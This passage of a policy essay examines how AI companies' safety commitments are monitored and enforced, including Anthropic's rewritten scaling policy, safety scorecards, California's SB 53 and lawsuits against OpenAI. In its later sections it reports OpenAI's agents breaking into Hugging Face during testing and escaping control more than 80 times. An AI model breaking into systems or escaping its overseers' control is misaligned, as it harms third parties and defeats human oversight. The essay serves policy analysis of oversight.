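The smaller amendments both strengthened and weakened commitments. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Without such a request, Anthropic must commission a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. In July, Anthropic cut the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some details.

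### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it for about a year. He argued that rigid promises can make a company work on the wrong things. In his view, the ASL-3 goal of resisting jailbreaks had worked well because it was difficult but achievable, while the ASL-3 security goal had mixed results. Staff disagreed about what the security goal required, and he thought one reading was not very ambitious and another was not realistic. The next levels seemed to require protection against the best-resourced states, perhaps within two years, and he saw no way to get there in time without pausing, possibly for years. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not take effect soon.

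He also thought that a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good. As long as the evidence of danger was ambiguous, he expected outsiders to see Anthropic as alarmist and rivals to see an opportunity. He did not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but did not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had sold the policy as a much firmer commitment. By his account, Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Other critics said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. *Anthropic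 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the change, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed that Anthropic had broken its commitments.

Karnofsky is right that Anthropic always reserved the power to amend its policy and always had some kind of escape clause. But Habryka makes the stronger case about what Anthropic led people to expect, because the company's own publications put the promise up front and the exception in a footnote. Anthropic also rewrote the policy before the situation described in the exception had occurred. It justified the rewrite by the danger that one developer would pause while others raced ahead, but acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen".

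The timing fits the invented example, in which a company is better off amending early. Karnofsky thought that a change at the last possible moment could look much worse, but he was worried about the signal to other developers, not Anthropic's costs.

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the new policy but later accepted it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred that the company admit this rather than make a promise it would not keep. Invoking the escape clause instead of changing the policy would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they acknowledged that the change lost something, because a pause would have been a credible warning, and a report that finds the risk unacceptable while justifying a release will not get the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would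 copy the weaker promises without the Risk Reports.

Their case for candour is convincing to the extent that Anthropic's leaders had already decided not to pause. It is weaker if the old promise might have changed that decision when the time came, and nobody can now find out whether it would have.

### A delay without a promise

Anthropic then slowed down, though it had no general commitment to do so. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

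Anthropic's voluntary training delay counts against the view that companies slow down only when a written rule requires it. The sacrifice is fairly small, though, since smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Because Anthropic chose the delay freely, it can also choose when to end it, and its security or alignment work does not have to meet any published standard first.

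A longer delay would be easier if rivals slowed down too. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed limits shared among developers, which could help for this reason. Suppose that, in the invented example, $60 million of the $100 million weekly cost comes from losing ground to rivals. If all the companies stop together, a ten-week pause costs each one $400 million instead of $1 billion. That is less than the $500 million cost of breaking the promise, so the company keeps it, provided it can tell that the others have stopped.

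## Outside monitoring and legal enforcement

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has stopped training a model or kept any other promise about work it does in private. To hold a company to its framework, they need a promise specific enough to show what would break it, evidence of what the company did, and a way to impose consequences if the company breaks the promise.

Evidence matters because a company can quietly ignore a promise without rewriting it. In the invented example, suppose getting caught would cost the same $500 million in lost trust as openly dropping the commitment. If outsiders had only a 20% chance of noticing, the expected cost would be $100 million, and the company would keep its promise only if the pause were shorter than a week.

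Promises can also be smaller than they sound. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Because AI companies' computing power was growing exponentially, that amount might be a small share of OpenAI's total by 2027, though the promise was easy to mistake for a fifth of the company's computing budget. Without OpenAI's figures, outsiders could not check whether it kept the promise.

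### Keeping score

Stein-Perlman (2024) announced the first of these scorecards in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. He ran the site alone, in his own name and without funding. He listed actions that companies could take to make AI safer, then used public information to score what each company was doing.

A late version of Stein-Perlman's scores covered seven companies. The highest score for preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse of models that customers reach over the internet was 14%. The highest for preparing to protect models and code from the world's most capable hacking organisations was 5%, and five companies got zero.

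Stein-Perlman graded companies against what he thought they should do, so a zero did not mean that a company had broken a promise. AI Lab Watch had a separate page listing what companies had promised, which did not affect the scores. Relying on public information also limited what he could measure. He thought Google had better security than OpenAI or Anthropic, but he could not find objective public criteria that would show it.

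He could penalize companies only through publicity, and he admitted at launch that the site was not on track to get much. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025, five months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute gave the experts public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On existential safety, which concerns keeping control of far more capable systems, no company scored above a C-.

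The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause. Readers can check this finding against the published frameworks, so they need little trust in the graders. But the finding groups changes as different as Anthropic's dropped pause commitment and OpenAI's escape clause.

The letter grades require more trust. Some of the graders were already known for their views on AI before they saw the evidence. David Krueger initiated a 2023 statement on the dangers of AI, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored California's AI safety law. Each grader chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute published only the average grades, so an outsider cannot tell whether one harsh grader lowered a company's grade.

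Mistral, which came last, has complained about how the index treats open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer of such a model cannot monitor every user or withdraw the model later, so it will tend to score badly on any test of those safeguards. That is a reason to compare it with similar companies, but it still lacks the safeguards. Mistral also lost marks because it had not published a full safety framework, which is unrelated to open weights.

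The index's biggest weakness is probably how little the graders could see. They ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, largely because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and the next month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of those tests. The graders had already identified this weakness and recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before using a model widely inside the company, but they couldn't see how serious the problem was.

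SaferAI grades the frameworks by a standard close to the one Campos proposed. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), its researchers applied 65 criteria to twelve frameworks, which scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. These ratings help judge how good a company's commitments are, but a company could get a perfect score without following its framework.

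In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight promises that dated from 2023. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies got zero. Some of those companies may have had good security without disclosing it, so the scores are a lower bound on what companies do.

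None of these groups can demand a company's records or fine it. A government can do both.

### What California's law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that work on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Mayer Brown, 2025).

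A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The duty to comply matters most because it gives the state grounds to act when a company ignores its own framework. The framework must address catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

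The law still leaves most of the substance to the company. A developer has to describe how it sets its capability thresholds, but it can set them wherever it likes and does not have to promise a pause.

A company can also change its framework without anyone's approval. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.law, requires a company to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that weakened a safeguard on 1 March could apparently act on the weaker version that day, while outsiders still had only the old version until 31 March.

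The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. That is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. The company in the invented example loses $100 million for each week of a pause, so it would lose $1 million in less than two hours. Fines for several violations could total more, and a public finding that a company broke the law would hurt its reputation, but the fine alone would not make a long pause worthwhile.

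Legislators had considered a stronger version of the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and added an exemption for false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The amendments also removed a requirement that companies publish risk assessments for models they used only internally. Companies would instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which would keep them confidential.

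The amendments also made it harder for outsiders to get evidence from staff, who may be the only people able to tell the state that a company has skipped a test. The amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes had narrowed who qualified.

The case for a light law is reasonable. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose their reasons, and the government checks what they claim. This is close to what Karnofsky hoped voluntary policies would lead to, but it depends on the government being able to check those claims.

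### An early accusation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

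OpenAI denied this and called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous", according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. In the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had explained that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and was relying on substitute tests.

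Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release, and this seems right whichever reading is correct. SB 53 makes it easy to amend a framework, so a company that finds a mistake in its own has little excuse for correcting it in a report on the model it is already releasing.

The vague thresholds that Campos had criticized had become a legal problem. A state lawyer would have to prove what the safeguard clause meant and that the model had an ability its developer could not measure. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law required so little. He said a company could "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice and change it as needed.

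The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. At a hearing six months later, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The break-in that nobody had to report

SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A state emergency official told the same hearing that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold". The break-in happened during an evaluation, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, explained that the reporting rules cover a short list of events outside evaluations, such as physical injury, death or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model.

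The public learned what happened from OpenAI and from investigators it had invited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities well before that period. They also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well the company had responded. Their report established much more about the agents than about whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

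An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits of leading AI companies' safety practices. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the break-in. He wrote both bills and was running for Congress when he said so, but the case for audits does not depend on his opinion, because auditors whom a company must admit by law are better placed to ask difficult questions than invited outsiders who have agreed not to ask them.

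### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The cover page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. The complaint, however, opens with an argument about deception and danger. It accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

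This route to enforcement differs from the one SB 53 created. If a company uses voluntary safety promises to reassure customers, those promises can become evidence that it misled people. On this theory, they have some legal force even without a law about AI frameworks.

Bonta asked for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also asked for binding orders to stop the practices. These orders could matter far more than the penalties because they would give a judge authority over how OpenAI runs its tests.

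The investigation has already produced evidence that scorecards could not have provided. According to the state, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, after publicly disclosing 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta nevertheless accused the company of withholding details and answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. If an attorney general with subpoena power has this much trouble getting information, a volunteer reading published documents has very little chance of getting it.

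OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has yet decided whether the company misled anyone.

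Four days before the state sued, a group of advocacy organisations filed its own case under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and the plaintiffs want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property.

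### New York and Europe

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

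The European Union's rules are potentially much tougher. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Companies can show that they are meeting these duties by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, but those that don't sign must still obey the Act.

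Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and define an acceptable level of risk. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks to be within that level. This is much closer to an if-then commitment than anything in SB 53, although the company still chooses the level. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, the cost of six weeks of the pause in the invented example.

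### Promises the law may not reach

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish separate documents for legal compliance, alongside the voluntary frameworks that contain their if-then commitments. There are legitimate reasons to keep the two separate. A law might require details that do not belong in a company's general policy, and a company may want to try an ambitious safeguard without risking a fine each time it falls short.

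But separating the voluntary policy from the compliance document also lets a company decide which of its promises the state can enforce. For example, a company could promise in its voluntary policy to pause training if its security is inadequate, but promise in its compliance document only to assess its security and respond appropriately. If it then kept training with poor security, it might break the voluntary promise without breaking the enforceable one. The Midas Project's accusation assumed that SB 53 made OpenAI's Preparedness Framework binding. If a company has two documents, a regulator would first have to establish that the promise was in the compliance document.

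A company could still face legal action over the voluntary document. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could bring another case for deception. But both depend on what the company told the public, so a company can protect itself by promising less.

A California bill, the Assure Act, would address the shortage of evidence more directly. It would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Auditors could find out whether a company had followed its framework without waiting for a break-in. But unless legislators also set a minimum for what frameworks must promise, auditors would be checking the company against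 promises it had largely written for itself.
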